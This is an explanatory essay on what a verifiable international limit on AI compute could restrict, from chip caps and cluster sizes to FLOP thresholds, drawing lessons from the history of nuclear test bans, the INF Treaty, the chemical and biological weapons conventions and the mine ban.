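# What to restrict under a verifiable limit on AI compute: narrow and broad prohibitions

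## What can a limit on AI compute restrict, and what makes it narrow or broad?

Compute is the computing power used to train and run AI systems. Most of it comes from specialised chips in large data centres. Several research groups have proposed that states agree to limit compute, so that nobody builds AI systems capable of catastrophic harm before there are ways to control them. No such agreement is in force. The proposals concentrate on compute because the other main inputs to AI, data and algorithms, are information, which a state can easily copy or hide. Chips are physical objects, so Harack, Trager and colleagues judge them easier to control in ways that other states can check (*Verification for International AI Governance*).

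An agreement to limit AI compute must specify what it restricts, which can range from the chips themselves to particular kinds of research. A narrow prohibition bans only the conduct that worries its drafters and leaves other uses of the same technology free. A broad prohibition covers a whole category of hardware or activity, including parts that nobody objects to. Drafters may still prefer a broad prohibition because the parties need to verify each other's compliance, and outsiders can often detect a building full of chips more easily than they can learn what the chips are computing.

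### Chips, data centres and the work they do

An AI chip is a processor that performs many simple calculations at once, which makes it far better suited to AI work than the general-purpose processor in an ordinary computer. The usual reference chip is Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024.

Developers connect chips into clusters, with links fast enough for the chips to share one job. Meta trained Llama 3 405B on up to 16,000 H100 chips in a cluster of 24,000. Each server held eight directly linked chips, and the wider network connected chips at 400 gigabits per second, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024).

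Clusters sit in data centres. The research organisation Epoch AI defines an AI data centre as one or more neighbouring buildings that share a hardware owner or operator and run hardware specialised for AI. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) estimates that the largest in operation in November 2026, at New Carlisle in the United States, had a capacity of about 1,037 megawatts. The city of San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average. One site can run many unrelated jobs at once, so an observer can't tell what is running there from its size alone.

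The same chips can be used for pre-training, post-training and inference. Pre-training, the long first phase of training, creates a model by adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, as it processes large amounts of data. Post-training then modifies the model, for instance to improve its mathematics or programming. Inference runs the finished model, as when a chatbot answers a question. Developers increasingly let a model use more compute at inference to improve its answers, a practice that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes as widespread.

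Large training runs, the usual target of proposed limits, use only part of AI compute. OpenAI split its 2025 compute roughly equally between R&D and inference, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). In 2024, most of its R&D compute went to experiments rather than final training runs. A rule that limited all of OpenAI's chips to prevent one dangerous training run would also restrict much of its other work.

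### FLOP, FLOP/s and H100-equivalents

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as the multiplication of two numbers. A total in FLOP measures the size of a job, and above all the size of a training run. FLOP/s, operations per second, measures the speed of hardware. The two relate as distance does to speed, and a simple formula converts one into the other:

training FLOP = number of chips × peak speed of each chip in FLOP/s × utilisation × time in seconds

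Utilisation is the fraction of peak speed that the chips reach in practice. Meta measured between 38% and 43% for Llama 3 405B, so 40% is a reasonable working figure.

A cluster of 10,000 H100s, each with a peak speed of about 10^15 FLOP/s, performs 10,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 4 × 10^18 operations per second at 40% utilisation. It would reach 10^24 FLOP in 250,000 seconds, or just under three days. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) gives a figure of about 4 × 10^24 FLOP for the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which would occupy the same cluster for about twelve days.

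Fewer chips can do the same job if they run for longer. A thousand H100s would reach 10^24 FLOP in about 29 days, and sixteen would need about five years. A limit in FLOP therefore restricts the total computation a job can use, however long it takes, while a limit in FLOP/s restricts how fast a party can do any job.

Because chips differ in speed, analysts add them up in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would have the same total computing speed. Google's TPUv7 does about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Chips calculate faster with shorter, less precise numbers, so the comparison has to use a set number format. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* compares chips on 8-bit numbers. A draft treaty on the website If Anyone Builds It, the companion to a 2025 book on the dangers of superintelligence, uses 16-bit numbers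 and counts one H100 as 990 trillion FLOP/s. The choice of format rarely changes the ratio between two chips by much, but a treaty would still have to specify it.

### What a rule can name

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) catalogues the measures in eight proposals for international AI agreements and groups them by enforcement task. Sorted instead by what they limit, the measures fall into five categories, which run roughly from broad to narrow.

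**Production and ownership of chips.** Two of the eight proposals would cap how many chips manufacturers may produce. A related rule, a compute cap, limits how much AI hardware a party may own or operate, whatever the hardware is used for, so chips running a translation service count just as chips training a frontier model do. For example, a rule could bar any state from operating more than one million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's median estimate for OpenAI alone at the end of 2025 was about 1.7 million.

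**Size of clusters.** Scher and colleagues would ban keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would not affect individuals and small laboratories but would cover nearly everyone else. Its breadth also depends on how "together" is defined. The draft treaty on the If Anyone Builds It website counts chips as one cluster if they share a location, the links between their servers exceed 25 gigabits per second in total, or they work on a job jointly. Three servers with eight H100s each in the same building would exceed the limit even if no cable connected them.

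**Links between chips.** During training, chips constantly exchange updates to the model's parameters, and this traffic is far heavier than the text sent and received when a model answers questions. Scher and Thiergart (2024) base a rule on this difference in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. In their example, 128 chips form a "fixed set", with fast links to each other and very slow links to anything outside the group. The owner can still serve users, but cannot efficiently combine many such groups for a large training run, even a harmless one.

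A limit can restrict training runs above a compute threshold, which is an amount of FLOP or FLOP/s above which a rule applies. Scher and colleagues would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. This rule does not cover inference or small-scale training.

Drafters must also decide which operations to count. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) recommended counting only pre-training, partly because later fine-tuning usually added only about 1% to the total. The recitals of the European Union's AI Act also count post-training. Ignoring post-training makes a threshold narrower than it appears, and developments since 2024 favour including it. *AI Safety Report 2026*, heise online's news account of the international report, describes capability improvements as coming increasingly from post-training.

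A limit can restrict particular **kinds of research, model or use**, and a rule of this type can come closest to the conduct that drafters fear. Scher and colleagues would also restrict research that makes general-purpose AI more capable, with explicit exceptions for applications such as self-driving cars. Anthony Aguirre's essay *Keep the Future Human* distinguishes by type of model. It proposes strict liability for developers in general, with safe harbours for AI that is "weak" (below human experts at its intended tasks) or "narrow" (built for a fixed and limited set of tasks).

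The order is only approximate. A research ban applies even to a mathematician with a whiteboard, whom a limit on chips would not affect, and Scher and colleagues concede that theirs must be "somewhat broad within AI". The breadth of hardware rules also depends on how they define an AI chip. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to a forecasting scenario, sets a threshold just below the performance of Nvidia's leading chip of 2021 and counts only chips at or above it. The draft treaty would allow its definition to extend to hardware that people can effectively repurpose for AI. Harack and colleagues point out that the best gaming chips come close to specialised ones. They note that exempting weaker hardware makes an agreement much easier to implement but leaves a significant share of AI work ungoverned, at least at first.

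### Breadth and strictness

A rule's breadth is the range of hardware or activity it covers, which is separate from its strictness, or what it requires within that range. A rule may require a party to stop an activity, to obtain a licence for it, or only to declare it and accept monitoring.

A registry of chip locations is broad but mild, because it covers every AI chip and forbids none. Seven of the eight proposals in Koopmanschap and Barten's survey include one. A halt to chip production would be broad and absolute. US Executive Order 14110 of 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, was mild and fairly narrow. It required companies to notify the government of training runs above 10^26 operations and to report their safety tests. Scher and colleagues' proposed ban on training runs above 10^24 FLOP covers one activity and allows no licensed exceptions.

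A single proposal can also vary strictness within one category. Scher and colleagues' scheme bans training above 10^24 FLOP, requires approval and monitoring between 10^22 and 10^24, and leaves training below 10^22 unrestricted. Someone could object to the ban but accept the monitoring, and negotiators could change either threshold without changing the other.

Heim and Koessler suggest that duties should be lighter when the measure that triggers them tracks risk more crudely. They also suggest setting higher thresholds for stricter duties, so that fewer parties fall under them.

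### Compute as a stand-in for dangerous capability

People propose limits on compute because they worry about what AI systems might be able to do. Heim and Koessler trace the connection from compute to risk. More training compute lowers a model's loss, a measure of its prediction errors. Lower loss tends to bring greater capability, and greater capability tends to bring greater risk. Each of these relationships is imprecise. Larger models have done worse than smaller ones on some tasks, and some capabilities appear to arrive in jumps while loss falls gradually. Risk also depends on how many people want to misuse a model and how well society can defend itself. Heim and Koessler call training compute a "very crude proxy for risk".

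Any rule that relies on compute will therefore cover some harmless work and miss some dangerous work. A ban above 10^24 FLOP would stop a very large weather-forecasting model but permit a small model that is good at designing pathogens. Lowering the threshold catches more dangerous work but also bans more harmless work, and raising it does the reverse. Any exact figure is somewhat arbitrary, as the legal institute LawAI accepts, much like setting a speed limit at 65 miles per hour rather than 66.

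A broad limit can still be under-inclusive. A state that complied with a cap of one million H100-equivalents would have enough hardware, on paper, to reach 10^24 FLOP in about 42 minutes. The cap would restrict how many runs the state could complete and how large they could grow, but the state could still attempt any run.

A rule that limits capability directly is hard to apply in advance, because a developer can estimate the compute of a training run before it starts but nobody can test a model that does not yet exist. Such a rule is also hard to specify. Scher and Thiergart think an ideal agreement might permit only development that comes with an approved argument for its safety, but they find the science of AI safety too immature to define that rule, so they use a compute threshold instead. Aguirre wants limits that are as unambiguous as possible, and regards compute as much easier to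 control than the capabilities of complex software.

Specialists in domestic regulation are more wary of relying on compute thresholds. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) argues that compute thresholds should not set the conditions for allowing a risky activity. Heim and Koessler would use them as a first filter to pick out models for closer testing, then base most later decisions on the test results. A treaty that bans every training run above a fixed number of FLOP does what both papers advise against. Scher and colleagues defend the ban by arguing that nobody knows at what scale training becomes dangerous, and that a mistake could be irreversible.

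Part of this disagreement comes from the setting. A regulator can order a company under its jurisdiction to hand over a model for testing. Between rival states, the tester would first need proof that the model is the one in use, and Scher and Thiergart expect that many important properties will remain hard to verify even then. The filter is the better design when the parties can trust the tests, but when they can't, there is a stronger case for a crude number that both sides can compute, even though it restricts more than necessary.

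Over-inclusion could shrink over time. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) says that any definition of dangerous models will probably be over-inclusive, and suggests exempting every model expected to perform worse than one already shown to lack dangerous capabilities. The rule would then narrow as regulators learned more. Under-inclusion, however, tends to grow, because better algorithms get more capability from the same number of FLOP.

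## Why have some arms-control treaties banned more, and others less, than their makers wanted?

Like the drafters of a compute limit, negotiators of earlier arms-control treaties could rarely check for exactly what they feared. Some of their treaties left out activity that one side badly wanted to stop, and others covered activity that nobody minded. Verification explains much of this mismatch, but bargaining, military interests and the wish to stigmatise a weapon also played a part. The nuclear test treaties are a useful first example because largely the same governments restricted tests by location in 1963 and by size in 1974, then agreed to ban them all in 1996.

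### Nuclear tests

Public opposition to nuclear testing grew out of alarm about fallout, the radioactive debris that open-air explosions spread over great distances. In March 1954 an American test at Bikini atoll in the Pacific yielded about 15 megatons, almost double the prediction, and its fallout gave the crew of a Japanese fishing boat radiation sickness. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union began talks in 1958 on ending all tests. The U.S. Department of State's history accompanying the *Treaty Banning Nuclear Weapon Tests in the Atmosphere, in Outer Space* identifies verification, especially of underground tests, as the most persistent barrier. Seismometers abroad registered underground explosions as tremors that analysts could not always distinguish from small earthquakes.

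A conference of experts in Geneva that summer proposed 170 to 180 monitoring posts on land and ten on ships. The experts agreed that inspectors would still have to visit the sites of some tremors, but the Soviet government regarded such visits as a cover for spying. In August 1960 it offered three inspections a year, while the United States suggested 20, according to Time's *World Test Ban Chronology*. The Soviet government withdrew its offer in November 1961. By February 1963 the United States had come down to seven, and the Soviet Union said it might accept two or three.

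An article in War on the Rocks, a national-security publication, argues that neither number came from seismology and that both were political judgements about how much uncertainty a government should accept. The U.S. Department of State history gives more weight to technical evidence, linking the American reductions to new information about detection. The two accounts are compatible, because better seismology reduced the number of ambiguous tremors but governments still had to decide how many of the remaining ones to leave unexamined.

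The talks on a full test ban ended on 15 July 1963, when the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev told the American and British envoys in Moscow that he would permit no inspections. According to the U.S. Department of State's *Editorial Note* on the meeting, the envoys replied that their governments would accept a ban without inspections in the atmosphere, outer space and the sea. Each side already trusted its own means of detecting tests in those environments. The Western powers had offered the same fallback in August 1962. The negotiators finished the treaty within ten days, and underground testing remained legal.

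The treaty was also broader than its purpose required, because it covers "any other nuclear explosion" in the three environments, including explosions for peaceful work such as excavation. The acting US secretary of state, George Ball, explained to President Kennedy that without additional controls it would be hard to tell a peaceful explosion from a weapon test. Bargaining also contributed. *Summary of Print Volume VII*, a U.S. Department of State record of the talks, says that the Western draft would have allowed peaceful explosions if the parties agreed to them. The United States gave up that clause in exchange for Soviet acceptance of a right to withdraw from the treaty.

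The treaty reduced fallout but did little to slow weapons development. It banned the tests that negotiators could monitor from outside, and the weapons programmes moved their testing underground, where it was still allowed. In August 1963, the month of the signing, American agencies began preparing a series of higher-yield underground tests. The National Security Archive (2013) documented that some underground tests by both superpowers also leaked radioactive gas and particles across borders.

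In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in the Threshold Test Ban Treaty to limit each underground nuclear test to 150 kilotons, roughly ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. According to *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993), the US arms control agency recommended 75 kilotons, President Nixon proposed 100 in Moscow, and his secretary of state raised the figure to 150 overnight because the secretary of defense would accept nothing lower. Officials thought that seismic stations outside the testing country could monitor any of these limits. Van der Vink and Paine conclude that 150 was most likely chosen because it disrupted the American weapons programme least. The limit also took effect only in 1976, which gave both sides almost two years to test larger warheads first.

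A threshold changes what monitors have to establish. Detecting a 150-kiloton explosion and identifying it as nuclear was easy, but estimating its yield was, in the words of *Seismic methods for verifying test ban treaties*, "remarkably contentious". Analysts measured the strength of the seismic waves and worked backwards through a formula:

seismic magnitude = A + B × log(yield) + correction for local geology

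The constants A and B came from past explosions of known yield, mostly American tests in Nevada. Hot rock beneath Nevada weakens seismic waves, so the formula overestimated explosions above cooler rock, as at the Soviet sites. For an 80-kiloton American explosion in Alaska in 1965, it gave 300 kilotons. With an error of that size, a lawful test of 40 kilotons would look like one of 150.

The treaty's negotiators had foreseen some of this. Under an understanding reproduced in FAS's *Threshold Test Ban Treaty*, one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as violations. The two sides also promised to exchange data from tests of known yield, but only after they had ratified the treaty. These data would have helped them correct yield estimates for geology. The US Senate delayed ratification partly because senators doubted that anyone could measure Soviet tests well enough, and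 the exchange did not take place until 1988. By then the Reagan administration had accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations, and *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests* (Evernden and Marsh 1987) had attributed incorrect claims of cheating to a failure to allow for geology.

New protocols in 1990 gave each side the right to inspect the other's tests above 35 kilotons on site. For tests above 50 kilotons, it could also measure the underground shock wave directly, with equipment as close as 35 feet to the explosion. The treaty entered into force that December, sixteen years after it was signed. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *U.S. Capability to Monitor Soviet Compliance with the Threshold Test-Ban Treaty* (1990) ruled out any major past violation but left open the possibility of a few slight ones. The committee judged that a test slightly over the limit might still go unproven,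 but that the Soviet Union would have to dig a huge cavity, at a cost of hundreds of millions of dollars, to hide a 300-kiloton test.

People disagree about how much of the delay was due to verification. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence reports that successive administrations judged outside monitoring to be insufficient. Van der Vink and Paine argue that the Reagan and Bush administrations opposed further limits on testing and used uncertainty about yields to delay them. Paine worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, and both men write as critics of those administrations. Still, the outcome fits their account fairly well, since officials had originally thought that even a 75-kiloton limit could be verified, and better data revealed no major cheating. The technical doubt was real but small relative to its political influence.

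A companion treaty of 1976 applied the same 150-kiloton limit to individual peaceful explosions. The Soviet Union wanted to keep using these for large engineering projects, but the U.S. Department of State's *PNE Treaty* explains that there was no essential difference between a peaceful nuclear device and a weapon. Without the second treaty, either side could have tested a large warhead by claiming that the explosion was for excavation.

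The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty of 1996 removed the threshold and prohibited every nuclear explosion anywhere. During the negotiations the nuclear powers had considered permitting very small tests, but they favoured different ceilings, from a few pounds of TNT equivalent to hundreds of tons, and zero was the only limit they could all accept. It was also the hardest to verify. About 300 sensor stations around the world monitor for tests, according to Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*. They would readily detect a large explosion but might miss a very small one.

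Opponents of the test ban made verification a central objection. Spring (1999), *The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty*, called a zero-yield ban unverifiable. The paper was written for the conservative Heritage Foundation as the US Senate prepared to vote, and it cited press reports that intelligence agencies could not decide whether Russia had carried out a small test that September. The treaty also doesn't define "nuclear explosion", so states can dispute whether a tiny experiment counts as one. In 2019 the director of the US Defense Intelligence Agency said that Russia was probably not keeping to the zero-yield standard, which Russia denied.

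Supporters of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty argue that weapons designers usually learn less from a test too small to detect, and that a treaty can be worthwhile even if some minor violations go unseen. The US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999. It can enter into force only when 44 named states have ratified it, and the United States and China have not. Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. The treaty's sensor network is already operating, but on-site inspections, which could investigate a doubtful signal, are not available until the treaty enters into force.

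### Intermediate-range missiles

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 was easier to verify because it banned a whole class of missiles, conventional as well as nuclear. In the late 1970s the Soviet Union began to deploy the SS-20, a mobile missile that could reach any capital in Western Europe. NATO responded from 1983 by deploying American Pershing II ballistic missiles and ground-launched cruise missiles. Both sides worried about nuclear weapons that could arrive within minutes, but the treaty banned all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, including those with conventional warheads. An observer could estimate a missile's range from test flights but could not see which kind of warhead it carried. The treaty did not cover missiles on ships and aircraft, although they could carry the same warheads to the same targets.

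At the Reykjavik summit in 1986, the two leaders had discussed removing these missiles from Europe while letting each side keep 100 warheads elsewhere. Under that arrangement, a satellite photograph of an SS-20 in Siberia could not have proved a violation unless the United States also knew how many others existed and whether this one belonged to the permitted group. The permitted force would also have needed factories, spare parts, trained crews and practice launches, any of which could have supported a hidden force. When the limit fell to zero, a single missile, test flight or active base became evidence of a violation. Krass (1996), in *The Costs, Risks, and Benefits of Arms Control*, writes that this made monitoring much easier than tracking limited numbers, and that satellites could photograph the former bases less often.

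The effect of a complete ban depends on the smallest violation that would matter. Even a small force of banned missiles needs launchers, bases and crews, which make it fairly conspicuous, so the INF Treaty's complete ban removed most of the ambiguity. A useful nuclear experiment, however, might release almost no energy, so setting the test ban's limit at zero moved it into a range where the instruments were weak.

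Even the INF ban did not fully separate forbidden missiles from permitted ones. The Soviet Union could keep the SS-25, an intercontinental missile with a range above the treaty's upper limit. Its first stage looked from the outside like that of the banned SS-20, and the same factory at Votkinsk in Russia had assembled both. A large canister leaving the factory could have held either missile. The treaty therefore let American inspectors live beside the plant and check outgoing traffic around the clock for up to thirteen years. Soviet inspectors had an equivalent post outside a factory at Magna in Utah.

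These two posts cost the United States about $12.4 million a year in 1989 dollars, around ten times as much as all of its short inspection visits. Krass doubts that they were worth the money. Any rule that bans one item but permits a similar one can likewise require permanent monitoring, even when the ban is complete.

By 1991 the United States had destroyed 846 missiles and the Soviet Union 1,846 under the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty. Verification was only partly responsible. Krass argues that neither side had a military reason to cheat after Mikhail Gorbachev's reforms, and that inspections are most useful "precisely when they are least needed". The treaty ended in 2019, when the United States withdrew after accusing Russia of deploying a banned cruise missile. American officials had also complained that the treaty prevented them from matching China's missiles, many of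 them conventional. The inclusion of conventional missiles, which had originally made compliance simpler to judge, was thus one of the reasons for leaving.

### Chemical and biological weapons

Factories use poisonous chemicals to make plastics, dyes and medicines, and the equipment that grows bacteria for a vaccine can also grow them for a weapon. Negotiators could not completely ban the materials for chemical and biological weapons, so they defined both prohibitions by purpose. Such a rule is narrow, but inspectors must judge purpose, which they cannot see directly.

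The Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1993, treats every toxic chemical as a weapon unless a state intends it for a permitted purpose and holds types and quantities that fit that purpose. Chlorine bought to purify water is lawful, and chlorine put into a bomb is a chemical weapon. The convention then adds three lists, called schedules, which turn part of this judgement into measurement:

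- Schedule 1 contains chemicals with little use except as weapons, such as the nerve agent sarin. A state may hold no more than one tonne of them in total, for research, medicine or protection.
- Schedule 2 contains chemicals that have some commercial use but are a significant risk, including ingredients of nerve agents and mustard gas. Plants must declare them above set amounts, which for most of the ingredients is one tonne a year.
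- Schedule 3 contains chemicals that industry makes in bulk, such as phosgene, a First World War gas that is now an ingredient of plastics. Plants must declare production above 30 tonnes a year, and inspections apply above 200 tonnes.

International inspectors compare the declarations with what they find at the plants. A state can also demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member state, declared or not, but no state used this power in the convention's first 25 years.

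The general definition still matters because the lists cannot cover everything. Chlorine is on none of them because too many industries depend on it. International investigators found that Syrian government forces had used it as a weapon after Syria joined the convention. The general definition, which is based on purpose, made that use a clear violation. The lists also lag behind chemistry. Parties added the Novichok nerve agents to Schedule 1 only in 2019, the year after an attack with one in Salisbury, England.

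One part of the Chemical Weapons Convention is deliberately broad. It lets police use tear gas against rioters but bars soldiers from using it as a method of warfare. Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, call this perverse because it bans a milder weapon in settings where armies may use lethal ones. They also argue that a simple rule such as "no gas" helps both sides know what to expect of each other. If some gas were allowed, soldiers under attack would have to decide which kind was being used.

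The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 also defines its ban by purpose. It prohibits biological agents and toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for peaceful or protective use. It has no list of banned agents, no numerical limits and no inspection body. A state that suspects a violation can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

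Biology explains some of the difference between the two conventions. An army needs tonnes of a chemical agent, so a limit in tonnes has some meaning. Bacteria multiply, so a laboratory that keeps a lawful sample of anthrax can later grow a large stock from it. Bacterial production is also hard to distinguish from legitimate work and is deeply integrated into civilian industry. Politics explains the rest of the difference. Talks on adding inspections to the biological convention ran from 1995 to 2001 and failed, and War on the Rocks lists disputes over commercial secrets, biodefence and export controls among the causes. The chemical industry had secrets too, but negotiators of the chemical convention reached a bargain on access to its plants.

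The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its weapons programme, much of it inside a nominally civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The United States suspected otherwise but had no right to inspect the site, and Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged the programme only in 1992.

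Inspections might not have been enough. Spring notes that United Nations inspectors had unusually intrusive powers in Iraq after the Gulf War, yet spent years there without obtaining a full account of its biological weapons. The case is strong evidence that a narrow ban without verification can fail badly, but weaker evidence that inspectors could have made this one work.

### Anti-personnel mines

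The mine ban is broader than it should have been if verification were the main reason for broad bans. Anti-personnel mines kill and injure civilians long after a war ends because most stay live in the ground for years. Self-destructing mines largely avoid this problem. A timer blows them up after hours or days, and if the timer fails, they stop working when their batteries run down. A 1996 international protocol allowed armies to scatter anti-personnel mines from aircraft or artillery if at least 90% destroyed themselves within 30 days and no more than one in a thousand still worked after 120 days.

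Governments rejected that approach in 1997, when they agreed on the Mine Ban Treaty, which prohibits all anti-personnel mines, including self-destructing ones. The United States asked for an exemption for the self-destructing mines that it packaged with anti-tank mines, and did not sign after the other delegations refused. Supporters of the full ban argued that some timers fail, and that a child can set off an active mine just as a soldier can. They also feared that an exemption for advanced mines would lead other armies to ask for exemptions.

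The treaty created no standing inspectorate, so easier inspection was not the reason for this breadth. Member states report their own stockpiles and their progress in destroying them. Scharre and Lamberth infer that the drafters understood how a complete ban could help stigmatise a weapon. The broad wording did help observers, because an aid worker who finds a freshly laid anti-personnel mine does not need to know whether it has a timer.

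The mine ban's exceptions are further evidence that verification was not the main concern. Its definition leaves out anti-vehicle mines, even those with a device that explodes when someone tampers with them. A person can set off some of these mines, so an observer has to examine how a mine works before calling it illegal. A drafter who cared mostly about easy checking would have removed this exception. Scharre and Lamberth observe that the ban looks simple, but its definitions contain the complicated rules that states needed in order to agree.

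More than 160 states joined the Mine Ban Treaty, and many of them destroyed their stocks of anti-personnel mines, but the United States, Russia and China stayed out. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, which all border Russia, gave notice that they would leave. They cited the threat of attack, not any failure to verify the treaty. A clear rule and the stigma against mines had helped create a broad ban, but they did not keep these five states in the treaty once their governments decided they needed the weapon.

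### Complete bans and partial rules

Scharre and Lamberth compare these cases with many others, going back to ancient prohibitions on poison. They argue that arms control must be both desirable and feasible to succeed. It is desirable when states fear a weapon's effects more than they value its military use. Its feasibility depends on whether states can agree on a clear line, comply with it, observe each other's compliance, and bring in everyone whose cooperation they need. They rank military value highest among the factors that affect desirability.

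Scharre and Lamberth find that complete bans usually last longer than rules that permit a weapon in some circumstances. States have largely respected bans on exploding bullets and on lasers designed to blind permanently. Early twentieth-century rules that allowed submarines and bombers to attack some targets but not others collapsed in wartime, as each side attacked a wider range of targets. Several arms treaties between Washington and Moscow were exceptions, working for years despite complicated limits. Scharre and Lamberth attribute this to the small number of parties and to the fact that the limits applied in peacetime.

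A complete ban can still be narrow. The laser treaty bans one kind of weapon in all circumstances, but it permits lasers that dazzle a soldier temporarily, so armies gave up very little. The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof, whose work Scharre and Lamberth draw on, finds that a ban is more likely to be effective when it is narrow and clearly defined. In a compute agreement, a prohibition on all training runs above 10^24 FLOP would be complete but fairly narrow. A cap of one million H100-equivalents would be broad but only partial, since chips would remain legal up to the cap and the parties would have to count them. The cap covers more, but that does not mean the historical preference for complete bans favours it.

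Another weakness of the evidence is that most of the cases fit several explanations. The partial rules that failed covered submarines and aircraft, which were extremely useful in war. Many of the complete bans that held covered weapons that armies could do without. States may keep complete bans because the line is clear, or they may agree to complete bans only on weapons they hardly need. A few dozen cases that differ in period, technology and number of parties are not enough to tell these explanations apart. Scharre and Lamberth suggest that a total ban on military aircraft or submarines might have succeeded where the partial rules failed, but nobody tried one.

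Judgements of success also vary. Scharre and Lamberth count the mine ban as largely successful, but it would rate lower by Crootof's standard because major producers never joined. Baker reports that the strongest verification system for each of three types of nuclear treaty has had no known major failure, though violations that nobody detected would not appear in that record.

Official explanations for why states failed to reach an agreement can mislead. In the strategic arms talks that began in 1969, President Nixon told his negotiators to demand on-site inspection if the Soviet Union proposed a ban on missiles with several independently aimed warheads. The chief American negotiator later wrote that Nixon must have known the Soviet Union was unlikely to accept this demand. SIPRI's 1985 chapter *The politics of verification* uses this episode to warn that governments sometimes raise the issue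 of verification because they do not want a limit. A historian who took such demands at face value would overestimate how often verification, rather than military interest, determined what treaties banned.

The scope of a ban is harder to set for new technologies, because drafters have to guess how a weapon will develop. In 1899 governments banned projectiles that spread poison gas, but the wording did not cover the canisters from which Germany released gas in the First World War. Scharre and Lamberth therefore advise drafters of early bans to focus on a weapon's intended effect and avoid technical details that may change. The biological convention did this, and its definition still covers pathogens identified since 1972, but it gave the other parties no way to find out the purpose of the work in Soviet laboratories.

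## How does the cost of checking a rule shape the choice of rule?

American inspectors would have needed to see much of the work in Soviet laboratories, including work unrelated to weapons, to judge whether it was peaceful. Access that proves compliance can also reveal secrets or weaknesses, a problem known as the transparency-security tradeoff. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that this tradeoff is the main reason states so seldom agree to limit their weapons.

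### How much monitoring is enough, and how much is too much

Arming is expensive, and an agreement could often give two rivals the same balance of power for less money. The usual explanation for the lack of agreements is that each side fears the other will secretly cheat. Coe and Vaynman think this is incomplete, because a state that intends to comply could let its rival inspect it. They try to explain why states so often refuse inspection.

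Their model has two states. One could arm in secret, and the other offers it concessions in return for restraint and watches for cheating. The first state complies if it expects to lose at least as much by being found out as it expects to gain by arming. Leaving out a small discount for future payoffs, the condition is:

chance of being found out × value created by the deal ≥ chance of success × gain from new weapons − cost of arming

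Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attempt to arm costs 1, has a 10% chance of success in a given period and would gain 60 if it succeeded. The expected benefit of cheating is 0.1 × 60 − 1 = 5. If the deal is worth 10, the chance of being found out must be at least 50%. In the model, a successful attempt becomes known at once, which accounts for 10 of those 50 percentage points. Monitors must therefore catch about 44% of the attempts that have not yet succeeded. Coe and Vaynman call this minimum the transparency requirement.

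There is also a maximum level of monitoring that the inspected state will accept. Inspectors who search a military base for banned weapons also learn how to attack the base. If they learn enough, their government may gain more by exploiting the information than by keeping to the agreement, and the inspected state can foresee this. If that point comes when monitoring is good enough to catch 60% of attempts, any level between 44% and 60% would satisfy both sides. If it comes at 30%, which is below the 44% minimum, no level would satisfy both, and the states go on arming even though they would both prefer a deal.

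States can avoid the problem if satellites and spies already provide enough information, because neither side then has to admit inspectors. Where they need inspections, whether they can agree depends on how much else the inspections would reveal. In the model, if inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, the two states could always reach a deal, however tempting it was to cheat. Monitoring would not have to be perfect, because a state that cheats risks losing the benefits of the deal.

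The choice of what to restrict affects both limits. Coe and Vaynman compare a ban on producing the explosive material for nuclear weapons with a ban on turning that material into weapons. Production is slow and happens in a few large plants, while weapons work is small and quick, resembles the testing of ordinary explosives and could happen on many military bases. Inspectors would have to visit those bases to check the second ban, and they would see far more secrets there than at the plants. Drafters may therefore do better to restrict an earlier, more visible step than the one they fear.

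By the same reasoning, a complete ban is not always easier to check than a higher limit. A limit of zero made violations of the intermediate-range missile treaty easier to recognise. But Coe and Vaynman point out that a limit of zero nuclear weapons needs closer monitoring than a limit of a hundred, because a few hidden weapons would then change the balance of power much more.

### Iraq, battleships and missiles

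Coe and Vaynman test their argument on three groups of negotiations, covering arms races that account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. In the most striking case, Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but went on obstructing inspectors. Almost all the visits it obstructed were to presidential palaces or to the security organisation that protected Saddam Hussein. Inspectors had good reason to investigate that organisation, which had also concealed the weapons programmes. Meanwhile, the United States was supporting attempts to overthrow Saddam, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. In captured recordings, Iraqi officials discuss whether inspections would endanger the regime. American officials interpreted the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

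Between the world wars, the great powers agreed to limit battleships but not aircraft or armies. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, so spies and newspapers could follow its progress. Aircraft factories could switch quickly from civilian to military production, and only inspectors could have monitored them properly. Britain opposed inspections partly because they would have revealed how little war material it had. British ministers feared that France would then stop believing Britain's promise to defend it.

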